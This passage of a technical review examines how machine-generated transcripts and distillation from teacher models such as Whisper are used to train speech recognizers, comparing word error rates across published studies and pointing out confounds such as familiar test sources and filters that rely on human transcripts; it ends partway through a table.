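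The researchers trained a large model on these transcripts. It also learned from 1.15 million hours of audio without transcripts, by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Then they ran three rounds of noisy student training. In each round, the latest model relabeled the 575,000 hours, a filter removed labels with low confidence, and a copy of the first model trained on the new text. They also trained a much smaller streaming model, which transcribes as the user speaks. Its pseudo-labels came from the large model after round 1.

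| Model and labels | WER, voice search | WER, longer speech |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, original labels | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Large model, original labels and untranscribed audio | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Round 1 of pseudo-labels | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Round 2 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Round 3 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Streaming model, original labels | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Streaming model, original labels, further tuning | 5.5% | 2.9% |
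| Streaming model, pseudo-labels | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Streaming model, pseudo-labels, further tuning | 5.5% | 2.6% |

The further tuning trains a model to reduce its expected number of word errors directly. It lowered the word error rate of the model trained on the original labels to 5.5%, the best result with those labels. Compared with that result, pseudo-labels give 7% fewer errors instead of 14%. The same tuning made the pseudo-label model worse on voice search. This would be another sign that the original transcripts are of lower quality if the tuning used them, but Hwang and colleagues do not say which labels it used.

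The paper says that the two streaming models differ only in their labels, but it also describes the pseudo-label training as running "on top of" the model trained on the original labels, which would mean that one model had more training. A test with the large model suggests that the starting point matters little. Three versions with voice search word error rates of 5.3%, 4.5% and 4.3% all reached 4.1% after training entirely on pseudo-labels. The 5.3% version had previously been trained only on YouTube captions.

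Users also compared the two untuned streaming models. They preferred the pseudo-label model 30 times and the other 8 times. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on reference transcripts.

Hwang and colleagues then varied how many hours kept their original labels when the large model trained on the round 1 model's pseudo-labels.

| Hours with human labels | WER, voice search | WER, longer speech |
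|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 330 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| All | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The mixture with 1,000 hours did best, but its lead over pseudo-labels alone is only 0.1 points, which could be chance. For the streaming model, adding 1,000 hours made no difference. It is clearer that keeping all the original labels is worse, since every mixture did better.

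The paper still advises keeping some human labels. It warns that relying only on pseudo-labels over several rounds makes the labels worse through confirmation bias, though it reports no measurements of this. The first teacher also needed all the original transcripts.

The source of the audio affected the small model more than the large one. When the small, streaming model learned from pseudo-labels for the 27,000 hours of voice search, its WER was 5.1%. With 900,000 hours of other voice searches, it was 5.4%, and with 150,000 hours of more recent ones, 5.5%. The large model's WER stayed between 4.1% and 4.2%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the kind of speech. The teacher had also trained on human transcripts of the 27,000 hours, so its labels for that audio may partly reproduce those transcripts, which could also explain the difference.

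None of these experiments compares machine labels with human transcripts on the human-transcribed recordings alone. The study therefore shows that a strong teacher's labels can train better models than a mixture that is three quarters filtered captions, but not that they train better models than careful human transcripts.

### Why consistency may matter more than accuracy

Hwang and colleagues describe their pseudo-labels as "more consistent than the human labels", though they did not measure consistency. Transcribers have different habits. Suppose that when people say "gonna", 55% of transcribers write "gonna" and 45% write "going to". Neither is a mistake, but a model trained on both has to divide its probability between them. The lowest average loss it can reach on that phrase is

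−(0.55 × log 0.55 + 0.45 × log 0.45) ≈ 0.69

which is almost the same as for a coin toss. If a teacher always writes "gonna", the loss can fall to zero.

Inconsistent labels also require far more data than labels from a consistent teacher. In about 16% of random samples of 101 such clips, "going to" will be the more common label. A model trained on "gonna" spoken in many voices and sentences may therefore learn to write "gonna" for some of them and "going to" for others. If the test transcripts always use "gonna", each "going to" counts as an error.

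Consistency is harmful when the teacher is consistently wrong, and less accurate labels can then produce a better model. For example, human labels might be wrong on 20% of words, with the mistakes scattered at random, while a teacher is wrong on only 5% but always makes the same mistakes. With enough data, a student trained on the human labels could learn the correct form of every word, but one trained on the teacher's labels would learn all its mistakes. Consistent labels help most with style, or when there is too little data for scattered mistakes to average out.

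A simpler explanation for Google's result may be that the teacher was more accurate than the YouTube captions, but nobody has published an error rate for either set of labels.

### Whisper large-v3 learned from large-v2

OpenAI used machine labels on a larger scale to train large-v3, the third version of its largest Whisper model. According to the model card for OpenAI's *Whisper*, large-v3 trained for two passes on 1 million hours of audio with weak transcripts and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. A later card, OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*, describes this as more than 5 million hours of "labeled data", although large-v2 produced about 80% of the labels.

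The teacher and student have the same number of parameters, so this is self-training. OpenAI reports that the student makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. Ngo and colleagues found a smaller gain on short English recordings.

| Test | WER, large-v2 | WER, large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, harder) | 5.2% | 3.9% |
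| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 17.6% | 14.0% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| African American speech (CORAAL) | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| European Parliament (VoxPopuli) | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Average of all 14 tests | 12.1% | 11.7% |

Large-v3 did better than large-v2 on 11 of the 14 tests, but its average WER was only 3% lower. On CORAAL, it made 15% more errors. The cause could be how large-v3 handles short clips, rather than a weaker ability to recognize African American speakers' speech, because the two models had similar WERs on long CORAAL recordings (19.4% for large-v3 and 19.6% for large-v2). Ngo and colleagues transcribed those long recordings with a more elaborate decoding method.

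The VoxPopuli result is also doubtful. Artificial Analysis found that correcting the reference transcripts lowered large-v3's WER on VoxPopuli by 5.1 points, so much of its measured error came from mistakes in the references. Without a similar figure for large-v2, we can't tell which model is better on these recordings.

Results in other languages fit OpenAI's claim better. Zolkepli tested both models on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and measured the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. The rate for the typical language fell 23%, from 9.7% to 7.5%. On Malaysian speech, the WER fell from 35.4% to 31.8%.

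Pseudo-labels may not be the reason for these gains, because several other things changed:

- Whisper's original training set had 680,000 hours, so the amount of audio grew about sevenfold, and even the part with weak transcripts was larger.
- The spectrogram has 128 pitch bands instead of 80.
- The model has a new marker for Cantonese.

OpenAI has not published a version with only one of these changes. The model card also omits how large-v2 decoded the 4 million hours, whether anyone filtered the transcripts, and whether large-v3 trained on distorted audio. Labeling procedures and distortion made a large difference in the self-training experiments on audiobooks, so without these details it is hard to tell why large-v3 improved.

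### How Granary filters Whisper's transcripts

Large-v3 has itself become a teacher. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, describe how they used it to label a public collection of speech in 25 European languages. The audio comes from YouTube, the European Parliament and audiobooks. The YouTube recordings already had captions, some of them written by people. But the researchers found that machine transcripts consistently worked better for dividing the audio into segments, so they had Whisper transcribe these recordings again. Their pipeline for most of the audio is as follows:

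1. Cut long recordings into segments of at most 40 seconds. A voice detector finds the stretches that contain speech and leaves a small margin around them so that Whisper doesn't miss the first or last words.
2. Run Whisper once to identify the language, then again to write the transcript with the language specified.
3. Discard clips in which Whisper detects an unexpected language. For parliamentary recordings, where an interpreter is often audible, also discard clips with several languages or with a language probability below 80%.
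4. Discard transcripts with repeated word sequences, implausibly long words or phrases that Whisper often invents. One such phrase is a French subtitling credit for Radio-Canada.
5. Discard clips whose text is unusually long or short for the length of the audio, or which contains characters from outside the expected alphabets.
6. Ask a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to correct the punctuation and capital letters. If its version differs from Whisper's by more than 5% of the characters, keep Whisper's.

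The pipeline reduced 1.06 million hours of audio to about 643,000. It kept 75% of the parliamentary and audiobook recordings but only about half of the YouTube audio. Most of the checks detect text that is implausible in itself or in the wrong language, so a fluent sentence with one wrong word would usually pass.

To test the filters, Koluguri and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter recognizer on English parliamentary recordings. They compared their labels with those of MOSEL, an earlier project that also used Whisper large-v3 but filtered its transcripts less strictly.

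| Labels | Hours | WER, English leaderboard | WER, FLEURS | WER, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEL | 23,500 | 12.68% | 15.77% | 26.16% |
| Granary | 14,000 | 12.57% | 13.93% | 26.40% |

FLEURS is a set of sentences that volunteers read aloud in many languages. With 40% less audio, the Granary model did clearly better on FLEURS and about as well on the other test sets. In Croatian, 2,100 hours of Granary data gave slightly lower WERs than 2,700 hours from MOSEL. Since Whisper labeled both collections, these results show that careful labeling and filtering help, but not whether Whisper's labels are better than human ones.

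### Canary and Parakeet against their teacher

*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri et al., 2025) describes two NVIDIA speech recognizers trained on Granary. Canary, an encoder-decoder model with about a billion parameters, can also translate. Parakeet is a transducer with 600 million parameters. Both are smaller than Whisper large-v3, which has 1.55 billion.

Most of the 227,000 hours of human-labeled data mentioned in the paper are for translation. Of the 658,000 hours for speech recognition, 97% come from Granary and 3%, or about 20,000 hours, from the human-labeled collection. Training also included recordings without speech, to make the models less likely to output words that nobody said.

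On the English leaderboard, both students have a lower average WER than their teacher.

| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Canary | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (AMI) | 15.95% | 16.01% | 11.39% |
| Earnings calls (Earnings22) | 11.29% | 11.79% | 11.19% |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | 2.94% | 2.28% | 3.98% |
| TED talks | 3.86% | 4.29% | 2.80% |
| European Parliament (VoxPopuli) | 9.54% | 6.25% | 6.09% |
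| Average of all eight tests | 7.44% | 7.15% | 6.32% |
| Average without VoxPopuli | 7.14% | 7.28% | 6.35% |

Canary's lead over Whisper depends entirely on VoxPopuli, the test with the faulty references. On the other seven tests together, Canary does slightly worse than Whisper. Canary had also trained on a great deal of parliamentary speech, which is what VoxPopuli contains. Parakeet's lead is more convincing, since it beats Whisper on seven of the eight tests. Its largest gain apart from VoxPopuli is on AMI meetings, and the human-labeled training data included AMI recordings.

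Canary was less accurate than Whisper before its last stage of training, with an average WER of 8.36% in English. Sekoyan and colleagues then trained it briefly on a more balanced mixture that gave more weight to human transcripts and YouTube recordings and less to recordings from the Parliament. This lowered its WER to 7.15% on the leaderboard and from 11.0% to 8.4% on FLEURS. Since the mixture changed both the kind of speech and the source of the labels, we don't know how much of the gain came from human transcripts. Parakeet's last stage of training used 7,500 hours from the human-labeled collection.

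The results in other languages are more striking. The table gives the hours of speech recognition data and the WER on FLEURS for six of the 25 languages.

| Language | Granary hours | Human-labeled hours | Whisper large-v3 | Canary | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 4,010 | 14 | 68.9% | 18.3% | 20.5% |
| Greek | 11,009 | 25 | 27.0% | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| Latvian | 9,311 | 9 | 18.3% | 9.7% | 22.8% |
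| French | 39,227 | 1,990 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Russian | 20,460 | 1,716 | 4.2% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Italian | 22,962 | 515 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

Canary beats Whisper in 15 of the 25 languages, and Parakeet does so in seven. Canary does better in all 13 languages where Whisper's WER is above 8%, but in only two of the other 12, Spanish and French. Where Whisper is already accurate, training on its labels usually produced a model slightly worse than Whisper.

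The most extreme case is Maltese, where Whisper gets about 70% of words wrong on FLEURS, but a student model trained mostly on Whisper's Maltese transcripts gets less than 20% wrong. Granary's filters may have kept Whisper's better transcripts, and Whisper may transcribe parliamentary speeches more accurately than FLEURS recordings. The student's 14 hours of human transcripts probably helped too, since in the experiments with classroom recordings, training on thousands of hours of poor transcripts and then ten hours of accurate ones gave a much better model than training on either kind alone.

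The students also have an advantage because their human-labeled data includes training recordings from FLEURS, Common Voice and Multilingual LibriSpeech, the sources of all three multilingual tests. On these tests, Sekoyan and colleagues report average WERs of 8.1% for Canary, 9.7% for Parakeet and 9.9% for Whisper. These averages show that NVIDIA's training method works well as a whole, but a fair comparison of student and teacher would need recordings from sources that are new to both.

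### Training practice in 2026

Developers now commonly use machine labels for most of their training and save human transcripts for the end. The amounts they publish vary widely.

| Recognizer | Machine-labeled hours | Other transcribed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 4 million | 1 million, from the web |
| AssemblyAI's multilingual model | 1.62 million | 188,000 |
| Canary, speech recognition only | 638,000 | 20,000 |
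| Qwen3-ASR | about 40 million | not stated |

*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) describes how the speech company AssemblyAI filters machine labels. Two recognizers transcribe each recording, and the company discards the recording if the word error rate between the two transcripts is above 20%. This is meant to keep the student model from learning the biases of a single teacher model. The filter doesn't catch mistakes that both recognizers make.

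In an earlier AssemblyAI project, the benefit depended on the student model. In *Conformer-1* (2024), a model trained on 57,000 hours of human-labeled speech transcribed up to 520,000 more. Adding about 500,000 hours of these machine labels improved accuracy by 11.5% for a student that processes finished recordings, and most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 hours. A real-time student improved by 24.3% and was still gaining after 250,000 hours. This fits Google's results, because a real-time model cannot use later audio and so has more to learn from a teacher that can.

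The largest published collection belongs to Alibaba. Its *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of training:

1. An encoder learns from about 40 million hours of pseudo-labeled audio, mostly in Chinese and English.
2. The encoder and a language model train together on a mixture of sound, images and text.
3. The combined model learns the output format of a recognizer from a much smaller, separate set of speech. This set also includes recordings without speech.
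4. Reinforcement learning on about 50,000 recordings rewards better transcripts, which the report credits with making the model more stable in noise and on difficult speech.

The report doesn't say how much of the speech in the third stage has human transcripts. It also gives no results for a model trained without the pseudo-labels, so their contribution is unknown.

Alibaba's other recognizers get labels from several teacher models. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) lists Whisper and two of Alibaba's own models, Paraformer-V2 and SenseVoice. Even the model's later fine-tuning data, millions of hours in total, mixes human transcripts with pseudo-labels and synthetic speech. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (September 2026) and the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (October 2026) list the same three teachers.

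In the two Qwen-Audio models, the encoder first learns from untranscribed audio, then trains together with a decoder on machine transcripts. Alibaba then discards the decoder and connects the encoder to a large language model. This probably limits how much of the teachers' spelling and punctuation the finished recognizer copies, since it is mostly the decoder that learns those habits. Discarding the decoder protects less against words the teachers misheard, because those errors can also affect what the encoder learns about sounds.

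Other developers try to keep machine-made captions out of their training data, as OpenAI did for the first Whisper models and Ngo and colleagues did for OLMoASR. This is compatible with training on pseudo-labels, because machine-made captions on the web come from unknown and often outdated recognizers, while a developer who makes pseudo-labels can choose the best teacher model available, run it carefully and discard the transcripts that look wrong.

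## Can a smaller distilled model beat the teacher that labeled its data?

A smaller student model often beats its teacher on recordings from the collections it trained on. It usually does slightly worse on recordings from new sources, unless the teacher did very badly on them. Even its wins on familiar sources tend to depend on a filter that uses outside information, such as existing transcripts of the training audio.

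### Copying the transcript and copying the probabilities

Distillation usually combines two losses. One treats the teacher's transcript as if it were correct:

transcript loss = − Σ over tokens log P(teacher's token u | audio, teacher's tokens 1 to u − 1)

The other uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. It measures the difference between the teacher's probabilities Q and the student's probabilities P with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

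KL loss = Σ over positions Σ over possible tokens [ Q(token) × log (Q(token) / P(token)) ]

*Distil-Whisper* adds them with fixed weights:

total loss = 0.8 × KL loss + 1.0 × transcript loss

Suppose the teacher gives "kitchen" 60% and "chicken" 40%, and writes "kitchen". The transcript loss pulls the student toward 100% for "kitchen", while the KL loss pulls it toward 60%. The total is smallest at the weighted average, (1.0 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%) / 1.8, or about 82%. (In practice, the developers also flatten both models' probabilities before computing the KL loss, which turns 60% and 40% into roughly 55% and 45% and gives unlikely words more influence.)

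Most of the student's accuracy comes from training on the teacher's transcripts. In short training runs, students trained only on transcripts had a word error rate (WER) of 7.7% on new sources, and adding the KL loss lowered it to 7.4%. Adding a third loss, which made the student's internal layers resemble the teacher's, had almost no effect.

Neither loss contains information about what the speaker said, so if the teacher outputs "chicken", both push the student toward "chicken". A student that minimized them perfectly would produce the same transcripts as its teacher. Any improvement over the teacher must therefore come from the choice of audio, the removal of bad labels, or the student's failure to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes.

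### A student with two decoder layers

The 2023 student has 756 million parameters, about half as many as its teacher, Whisper large-v2. Its developers copied the teacher's whole encoder and kept it fixed during training. They cut the decoder from 32 layers to two, which began as copies of the teacher's first and last decoder layers. The student transcribes short clips 5.8 times as fast as the teacher because the decoder runs once for every token, while the encoder runs only once per clip.

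Because the encoder is fixed, both decoders receive the same representation of the audio. The student can therefore do better or worse than the teacher only in how it uses that representation, since it can't extract more information from the audio itself.

The training audio comprised 21,170 hours from nine public collections. Whisper labeled all of it, and the developers discarded any label with a word error rate above 10% when measured against the collection's existing transcript. They tested the student on short clips from collections used in training and from four that were not.

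| Short recordings | Source | WER, teacher | WER, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | Familiar | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | Familiar | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| TED talks | Familiar | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | Familiar | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, harder) | Familiar | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Average of 11 familiar tests | Familiar | 13.9% | 12.8% |
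| News read aloud in noisy places (CHiME-4) | New | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| Earnings calls (Earnings-22) | New | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | New | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Sentences read by volunteers (FLEURS) | New | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Average of four new tests | New | 9.1% | 10.1% |

The student beats the teacher on seven of the 11 familiar tests but only one of the four new ones. The familiar tests it wins are telephone calls, meetings, talks and web audio, and it loses on all the read speech. Transcription styles differ most for conversation, so some of these wins may come from matching the style of the collection's reference transcripts.

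The student loses more accuracy than its teacher, Whisper, when the source changes, although the paper describes their effective robustness as comparable. On the paper's reference test, a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, the two models have almost equal error rates, at 10.5% for the student and 10.7% for the teacher. On new sources, the student's error rate is one percentage point higher than the teacher's, and on FLEURS it makes about 50% more errors.

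Larger decoders make the contrast clearer. The developers trained students of several sizes for two passes through the data and tested them on development recordings, so the figures differ from those above.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | WER, familiar sources | WER, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 (teacher) | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| 32 | 16 | 11.3% | 5.4% |
| 32 | 8 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 32 | 4 | 12.0% | 6.5% |
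| 32 | 2 | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 16 | 2 | 16.0% | 10.5% |

Every student with a full encoder beats the teacher on familiar sources, but none does on new ones. The 16-layer student is 1.5 points better than the teacher on familiar recordings and 0.1 points worse on new ones. If it had become a better recognizer in general, it should have improved on both, so adaptation to the training collections is a better explanation. The paper lacks the obvious control, which is a full-sized teacher given the same further training on its own filtered transcripts.

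More audio from these collections didn't close the gap either. When the developers increased the two-layer student's training data from about 3,500 hours to 14,000, its WER on new sources fell from 7.8% to 7.4%. At 21,770 hours, it was still 7.4%, two points above the teacher's.

### A narrow win on long recordings

On four collections of long recordings that the student had not trained on, it beat its teacher by only 0.1 points. The two models make different mistakes.

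| Errors per 100 reference words | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Substituted words | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Deleted words | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Total | 11.7 | 11.6 |

The student substitutes 36% more words than its teacher, so it is clearly worse at identifying what people said. It makes up for this by adding less text. The developers also counted repeated five-word sequences, a rough sign of looping, and found 18,503 for the student and 23,792 for the teacher. (People repeat themselves too, so not every repetition is an error.)

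One of the four collections, clips from Stephen Colbert's late-night show, contains many uncommon words and shows the trade-off well. The student inserts fewer words than the teacher (1.0% against 3.0%) but substitutes more than twice as many (5.4% against 2.4%), and its total WER is 7.8% against the teacher's 6.3%. The student's two-layer decoder probably can't retain all of what the teacher learned about rare words.

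The student's lead also depends on how the teacher runs. Whisper can process only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so software has to divide longer recordings. For the comparison above, the developers cut each recording into overlapping chunks, had the models transcribe them in parallel, and joined the texts where they overlapped. Whisper's own method goes through the recording in order. It uses the model's predicted timestamps to decide where the next window starts, compares several candidate transcripts, and retries with more randomness when the output looks bad.

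| Long recordings | Student, chunks | Teacher, chunks | Teacher, its own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 12.2% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| Late-night show | 7.8% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Earnings calls (Earnings-22) | 15.1% | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| Earnings calls (Earnings-21) | 11.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Average of the four | 11.6% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| TED talks (familiar source) | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

When the teacher uses its own method, it beats the student on all four new collections. The student stays ahead only on TED talks, which were part of its training data.

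Chunk length also matters. On development recordings of TED talks, the teacher had a WER of 4.8% with 30-second chunks and 6.5% with 15-second chunks, while the student had 7.4% with 30-second chunks and 4.2% with 15-second chunks. A developer could therefore make either model look clearly better by choosing one length for both. The best lengths probably differ because Whisper trained on 30-second segments, while the student's training clips averaged about seven seconds. The developers tuned these settings before comparing the models, which is reasonable, but a lead of 0.1 points is weak evidence that one model is better when chunk length alone can change the result by several points.

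### What the filter contributes

The developers tested how strict the filter should be by training the two-layer student with different limits on how much Whisper's transcript could differ from the existing one.

| Largest disagreement allowed | Labels removed | WER, familiar sources | WER, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
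| 20% | 24.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 15% | 32.0% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

The teacher's WER on the same recordings is 12.8% on familiar sources and 5.3% on new ones. Without the filter, the student's WER is two points higher than the teacher's even on familiar sources. The student beats the teacher there only when the filter's limit is 10% or less. Without the existing transcripts, this student would not have beaten its teacher on either kind of source.

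Removing the worst 6% of labels provides nearly all the benefit on new sources. These are the clips where Whisper's text barely matched the existing transcript, because one of the two was badly wrong. Stricter limits add little on new sources, but they continue to lower the error rate on familiar ones, from 13.5% to 12.6%. This may be because a strict filter selects clips where Whisper's text happened to match the collection's style, which the student then learns. A strict filter also leaves mostly easy clips, which may be why it stops helping on new sources.

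### Newer students of Whisper large-v3

Kotoba Technologies' *Kotoba-Whisper (v1.0)* applies the same recipe to Japanese. The teacher is Whisper large-v3, and the student has a copy of its full encoder and two decoder layers. The training audio comes from ReazonSpeech, a collection of Japanese television recordings, and the filter again removes labels that differ from the existing transcripts by more than 10%. Written Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the table gives character error rates. The figures for the student with the least training data come from japanese-asr, the project's public collection of models and datasets.

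| Model | ReazonSpeech (familiar) | Common Voice (new) | JSUT read speech (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Whisper large-v3 | 14.9% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Student, medium portion of ReazonSpeech | 14.8% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Student, large portion (v1.0) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Student, all of ReazonSpeech (v2.0) | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.4% |

The final student makes 22% fewer errors than its teacher on television recordings and 8% to 18% more on the other two tests. Additional training audio improved all three results, but the student beat its teacher only on television, the source of that audio.

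The English models have improved too. According to its model card, *Distil-Whisper* large-v3.5 was trained on 98,000 hours of speech, more than four times as much as the previous version, with a longer schedule and distorted audio. The card reports a WER of 7.08% on short clips from new sources, down from 7.53%. Large-v3-turbo, OpenAI's own reduced version of large-v3, has a WER of 7.30% on these clips but does better on long recordings (10.25% against 11.39%). The card gives no figures for the teacher.

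On the Open ASR Leaderboard, large-v3.5 leads its teacher by 0.23 points on short clips, but this is weak evidence that the student is the better recognizer. The leaderboard includes AMI meetings, TED talks and VoxPopuli, which all supplied training audio for the 2023 student and probably for large-v3.5. VoxPopuli's faulty references also count against the teacher.

### Arabic dialects and the missing human labels

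The strongest results for students come from languages and dialects that Whisper transcribes badly. Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, distilled Whisper large-v2 into Arabic-only models. They tested these on five public collections and on television series in five dialects, which native speakers had transcribed for the study. The best student, trained on a sample of about 500 hours, had an average WER of 45.0%, compared with 55.1% for its teacher.

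That experiment still used existing transcripts to remove bad labels. Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024), in *uDistil-Whisper*, looked for filters that need no human transcripts of the training audio, since many languages have few. They tried six:

- A second recognizer, Meta's SeamlessM4T, transcribes the clip, and the filter measures how far its text differs from Whisper's.
- Meta's SONAR model converts both the audio and the text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the filter measures their similarity.
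- Two filters use the uncertainty in Whisper's own probabilities.
- An Arabic language model measures how plausible the text is.
- A speech synthesizer reads the text aloud, and the filter compares the result with the original recording.

Each filter removed about 27% of the clips. The SeamlessM4T and SONAR filters worked best. The SeamlessM4T filter ranked a label with a WER above 80% below an acceptable one about 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Whisper's own confidence.

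The next table shows student models with a full encoder and 16 decoder layers, trained on a sample of about 100 hours. None of the training audio came from SADA, a collection of mostly Saudi speech, or from the television dialects.

| Model | WER, five public collections | WER, SADA | WER, television dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Whisper large-v2 | 41.9% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| Student, no filter | 40.1% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
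| Student, filtered with existing transcripts | 35.3% | 66.9% | 61.1% |
| Student, filtered with SeamlessM4T | 36.3% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Student, filtered with SONAR | 35.5% | 58.7% | 60.6% |
| SeamlessM4T itself | 32.3% | 65.0% | 61.7% |

The student trained on labels filtered with SeamlessM4T beats its teacher by 5 to 6 points on every measure, even though it used no human transcripts of its training clips. Without a filter, the student leads by only about two points on the public collections and the television dialects, and it does slightly worse than the teacher on SADA. A smaller student with half of the encoder layers, also trained on unfiltered labels, does worse than the teacher on all three measures.

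However, the filter does use outside knowledge. The student never trains on SeamlessM4T's text, but the filter uses SeamlessM4T to select which of Whisper's transcripts the student learns from, and SeamlessM4T is more accurate than Whisper large-v2 on all three measures.

These results also vary a lot from run to run. In the earlier Arabic experiments of Waheed and colleagues, limiting disagreement with the existing transcripts to 20% or 80% gave WERs of 60.7% and 61.1% on the television dialects. A limit of 40% gave 66.9%, worse than no filter. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst, so chance may account for differences of several points between models trained on so little audio.

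### Is it adaptation to the test?

Four of the five public Arabic collections also supplied training audio, so adaptation to familiar sources can explain part of the gain on the public collections, but not the gains on SADA and the television dialects, which were new to the student. Specializing in Arabic might explain those gains. The student trained only on Arabic and didn't need to retain other languages, while Whisper has to handle nearly a hundred languages and trained on only 739 hours of Arabic.

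Further training on Arabic doesn't always help. Waheed and colleagues also trained Whisper large-v2 itself on human transcripts from two collections, mostly of standard Arabic. Its WER fell from 26.5% to 15.3% on one of them but rose from 68.2% to 93.2% on the television dialects. The students' training audio came from seven collections, and this variety may have prevented a similar decline. As with the English models, nobody has trained the full-sized teacher on its own filtered transcripts of the same audio. Doing so would show how much of the gain comes from the training data and how much from distillation into a smaller model.

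The teacher's word error rate (WER) predicts the result better than familiarity does. Waheed and colleagues tested their students on Casablanca, a larger collection of dialects, and repeated the experiment in Swahili. The table lists the tests from new sources in order of the teacher's WER. All the students used the SeamlessM4T filter.

| Test | WER, teacher | WER, student |
|---|---|---|
| Jordanian Arabic | 43.2% | 46.2% |
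| Swahili (LigAikuma) | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| Palestinian Arabic | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| Swahili (FLEURS) | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 58.1% | 61.8% |
| Emirati Arabic | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Yemeni Arabic | 81.4% | 64.8% |
| Algerian Arabic | 89.9% | 85.6% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 101.1% | 84.5% |
| Mauritanian Arabic | 108.3% | 87.9% |
| Swahili (DVoice) | 214.6% | 114.9% |

The student loses to the teacher on four of the five tests where the teacher's WER is below 60% and beats it on all six where the teacher's WER is higher. The student also loses on standard Arabic, which Whisper transcribes well, with a WER of 14.2% on FLEURS against the teacher's 11.4%. NVIDIA's Canary showed the same pattern across European languages, beating Whisper wherever Whisper's WER was above 8% and mostly losing elsewhere.

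A WER above 100% requires many inserted words, so much of the improvement in the last rows probably comes from suppressing runaway output. The error analysis in *To Distill or Not to Distill?* supports this. Among the roughly 10,600 television clips, 345 of Whisper large-v3's transcripts had a character error rate above 75%, most of them gibberish, repetition or text unrelated to the audio. Whisper medium had 635 such transcripts, and a distilled student had 108. (The analysis did not include the student's actual teacher, large-v2.)

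A student can easily improve on bad transcripts of this kind because a filter can recognize many of them, and the rest have too little in common for the student to learn a consistent mistake. The ordinary mishearings that make up most errors at lower error rates are harder to filter out. Most of the students that beat their teachers still get more than half of the words wrong on these tests.

### Correcting the student's own output

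All the students above learned from finished transcripts. During training, the decoder predicts each word with the teacher's earlier words as context, but in use it has only its own earlier words, including its mistakes, as context. If it has just written "on the chicken", it may never have trained on a sentence that continues from there.

On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text that it wrote itself. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient On-Policy Distillation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe the procedure for Ark-ASR, a recognizer with 600 million parameters:

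1. The student transcribes a recording.
2. The teacher, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-ASR, receives the same recording and the student's transcript. At each position, it computes probabilities for the next token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. The student's parameters change so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

If the student outputs "she left the keys on the chicken table", the teacher's probabilities after "on the" strongly favor "kitchen", and the student learns to favor it too. After "chicken", they favor "table", so the student also learns to continue correctly after a mistake.

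The loss covers only the most probable tokens of either model, a set U at each position:

loss = average over positions of τ² × KL( teacher's probabilities on U, student's probabilities on U )

Here τ is the temperature, which flattens both sets of probabilities when it is above 1.

Lin and colleagues first trained the student on 100,000 hours of transcribed speech, then continued with on-policy distillation on the same recordings. Their best version added a stage of ordinary training on 2,000 hours of teacher-generated data between these two stages. The Mandarin figures are character error rates.

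| Model | Mandarin, read speech | Mandarin, meetings | Mandarin, internet | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
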